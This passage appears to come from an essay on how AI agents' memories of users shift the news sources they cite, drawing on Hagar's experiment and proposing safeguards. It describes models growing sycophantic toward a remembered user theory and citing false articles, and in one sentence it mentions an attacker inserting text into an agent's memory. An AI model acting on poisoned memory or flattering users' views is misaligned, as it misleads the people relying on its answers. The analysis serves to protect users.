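Naming a publisher had by far the clearest effect, but the effect differed between the two companies' models. Without a memory, the Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles, so a preferred publisher mostly moved up a list that already included it. The GPT models cited only about three, and often added a preferred publisher they would otherwise have left out. When the note named a right-leaning publisher, the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers with that publisher among the first three citations rose from 24% to 78%. In such short lists, the preferred publisher probably replaced another source.

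### Politics, distrust and the houseplant

The average shift for Republicans was modest, at 0.125. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one among three citations changes the balance by 0.67, so the shift equals about one such swap in every five answers.

All six models favoured left-leaning publishers when they knew nothing about the user, with average scores between −0.10 for Fable 5.1 and −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The search results always contained three articles from each side, so a surplus of left-leaning articles can't explain this. The models may prefer left-leaning publishers, or the left-leaning articles may have answered the questions better. The citations for a Republican still leaned slightly left on average, but they were closer to an even split than those for a user whose politics the agent didn't know. Hagar suggests that the existing lean may explain why the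 note about a Democrat had so little effect, since the citations had less room to move left.

The two occupations made no clear difference. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that these models don't readily infer someone's politics from their job and choose sources to match.

The houseplant note tests whether any memory at all would have changed the citations. Averaged over the six models, it had no detectable effect, which is good evidence that the content of the other notes mattered. Results for single models are less certain. The houseplant note moved Opus 5.5's citations to the right by 0.133, presumably by chance, while the note about media distrust moved them by 0.173. Hagar reports the second shift as statistically significant, but it is only 0.040 larger than the first, so the difference between them deserves little weight.

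The note about media distrust also raised how often models cited the false articles, by an average of 6.3 points, but most of that rise came from Opus 5.5. It cited them in 24% of its answers without a memory and in 54% with the note. Fable 5.1 rose from 6% to 20% and Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%, but either change could be due to chance. The three OpenAI models never cited a false article in any condition.

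Hagar's count included citations that criticised the claims, so the 54% should not be read as the share of answers in which Opus 5.5 misled somebody. The note said that the user was developing a theory about the election, so a helpful answer might well bring up a popular false allegation to rebut it, though the rebuttal would still give the user a link to the false story. The false articles hardly ever appeared among the first three citations.

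The experiment may understate the influence of memory because its search results were fixed. An agent on the live web could also use what it remembers to write its queries, and so find different pages. But real memories contain many facts, and one remark about a newspaper might count for less among hundreds of others. Hagar cautions that his results may not carry over to commercial products, which handle memory in their own ways.

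### Why let users choose

The best argument for user control is that without it, someone else still decides what a model favours. Developers shape models partly by paying people to rate the models' answers, and these raters can be few. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe one project in which five contractors supplied half of the ratings and another in which about 20 people supplied 80%. They argue that users can legitimately disagree about values and should have some say in how a model treats them. Given the leftward lean in Hagar's experiment, a conservative who selects a few conservative newspapers may be correcting a slant rather than creating one.

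Users also know things that the compilers of general lists don't. A villager may know that a small local newspaper is careful, and a beekeeper may know which forum's members keep bees. Personal lists also limit how far a mistake spreads, since one person's bad choice mainly affects that person.

Recommendation systems on today's platforms infer what people want from what they click on, and the companies that run them profit from holding users' attention. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) proposes replacing these systems with "Attention Guardians", agents that learn people's preferences by talking with them. Someone could explain that they click on angry political stories but wish they didn't, and the agent could help them stop. Lazar would also allow such an agent to be modestly paternalistic, as long as it was open about it.

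This attractive idea suggests a reply to the worry that people will only choose sources that flatter them. Many people like a particular newspaper and would still want to know when it was wrong. But an agent learns this only if it asks, and the agents in Hagar's experiment never did. They acted on a bare fact about the user, much as a recommendation system acts on a click. Lazar also wants the guardian to be independent of the large platforms, whereas Google both stores its users' favourites and decides how much they count. *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (Lazar, 2024) criticises platforms for exercising this kind of power privately and with little accountability for bad decisions.

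### When the user is already mistaken

A personal list works badly for someone a bad source has already deceived. Pennycook and Rand found that people who know a fake news site tend to like it, so they are also the most likely to choose it. A reader who mistook the Kalamazoo Beacon for a real local newspaper might add it to their favourites, and an agent would then offer more of its stories about the same candidate.

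Dishonest publishers can encourage this. Google gives site owners two lines of code that put an "Add to favorites" button on their pages, and any site that publishes fresh content can qualify. Google's usual spam defences presumably still apply, but a scam site that persuades a visitor to press the button would have an advantage in that visitor's later searches. An attacker who could insert a sentence into an agent's memory might do even better, since the user would see no button and might not notice the change.

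Personal lists could also create echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. In the research Hagar reviews, audits of ordinary search engines found fairly little personalisation, but he thinks AI agents are closer to personalised social media. That comparison goes somewhat beyond his evidence, because he gave his agents notes directly relevant to the questions, while the earlier audits measured real search engines. Still, the effect of a single sentence shows that agents could easily become as personalised as social media.

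People may narrow their own searches even when an agent remembers nothing. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) compared ordinary web search with two conversational AI search systems, one of which showed references. The study used people's queries to measure selective exposure, the habit of seeking out information that fits one's existing views. Confirmatory queries averaged 1.5% with web search, 15.0% with the conversational system without references and 16.2% with the one that showed them. Both differences from web search were medium to large by the usual standards.

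One possible reason is that people type a few neutral keywords into a search engine but ask a chatbot a whole question that includes their assumptions. A person who asks why herbicides are ruining the soil is already directing the agent to pages that say they are. The experiment measured what people asked and didn't involve personal source lists, so it only indirectly suggests that a list of sources the user agrees with would add to a bias that conversation already encourages. However, Hagar cites research in which conversational AI improved people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet themselves.

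Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, makes the problem worse, and Hagar also cites evidence that memories can make models more sycophantic. An agent that remembers a user's theory could therefore favour sources that support it and then read them too generously.

Kirk and colleagues list two further risks. The first is that a model may treat a person as a typical member of a group. An agent would do this if it assumed that every Republican wanted the same newspapers. The second is that small biases in individuals can add up to a more divided society. This second risk limits the argument from autonomy, because people who vote or refuse vaccines based on false information affect others. Lazar accepts that people must coordinate as well as govern their own technology. Coordination is harder if their agents have given them different facts.

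### Combining choice with protection

Most of these risks concern facts, while the best arguments for personal choice concern values and tastes. A sensible agent would therefore let a user's preferences influence what it shows them, but not what it treats as true.

Suppose a user's favourite gardening blog says that a herbicide is safe for dogs, and a veterinary school says it isn't. If the blog is right 60% of the time on such questions and the school 80%, and the two are independent, the odds formula for conflicting sources gives a 27% chance that the herbicide is safe (1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375 to 1). If the agent treats the blog as 90% reliable because the user likes it, which doesn't make the blog more accurate, the agent calculates a 69% chance (9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 to 1) and concludes that the herbicide is probably safe. Hagar measured which articles the models cited, not what they concluded, so his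 results don't show how often models make this mistake.

A shared minimum standard would help protect users who choose badly. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules for personalised models. National or international law sets limits that nobody can change, the company adds its own restrictions, and users choose freely within both. Their proposal covers a model's general behaviour, but the same structure suits source lists. The law might bar fake shops, the company might exclude sites that impersonate news organisations or repeatedly publish falsehoods, and users could favour or block anything that remained.

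The standard should probably be low, because expert ratings identify the worst sites much better than they rank respectable ones. A high standard would also return most of the power to whoever set it. Kirk and colleagues did not test their framework, but Hagar's figures suggest what a minimum standard could do. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 cited the false articles in about a quarter of their answers even without a memory. Removing those articles from the search results would have prevented all of these citations, whatever the agent knew about the user, though that includes any citations used to rebut the false claims.

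A minimum standard doesn't prevent a user from picking ten accurate newspapers that all share the same politics. An agent could address this by adding the user's choices to its usual sources, as Google does in Top Stories, and by citing enough articles to leave room for other sources. The Claude models' long citation lists left such room in Hagar's experiment, though readers may not read that far down a list.

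Users should also be able to see and correct their preferences. Kagi shows all of a user's settings together. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode Citations With Source Preferences For Preferred Sources* that in October 2026 Google was testing a "Source preferences" button beside the citations in AI Mode, which opens the list for editing. These controls cover only the sources that users have chosen themselves. If an agent has a note that a user is a Republican, the user could read it without realizing that it affects citations, because it doesn't mention any newspaper. People are also often unaware of how much an agent remembers, according to research that Hagar cites. An agent could solve both problems by asking users before it chose sources based on such a note, in the spirit of Lazar's proposal.

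The most informative protection would be a notice that the user's preferences have changed the answer. The agent could answer with and without those preferences and report any important difference, such as "Without your favourite sources, I would have said that this product is unsafe for dogs." Hagar's matched trials are a research version of this comparison, and Kagi's switch lets users make it by hand for ordinary search results. Google's badge is a weaker substitute because it identifies a favourite source without showing what the agent would have used instead.

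Such notices would roughly double the cost of an answer, so they would make most sense for questions about health, money or voting. They would also have to ignore trivial differences. Models vary their citations from one run to the next, so an agent that announced every change would often be reporting random variation. Comparing the conclusions of several pairs of answers would be more reliable than comparing the citations of one pair, but it would cost more.

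Hagar tested whether memories change citations, not whether any of these protections would help, and Google's click figures don't address that question either. Information alone may not be enough. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, showing references did not reduce confirmatory queries, and NewsGuard's labels had no average effect on what people read. A notice that an answer has changed is harder to overlook than NewsGuard's coloured shield, but someone would need to test whether users act on it or switch it off.
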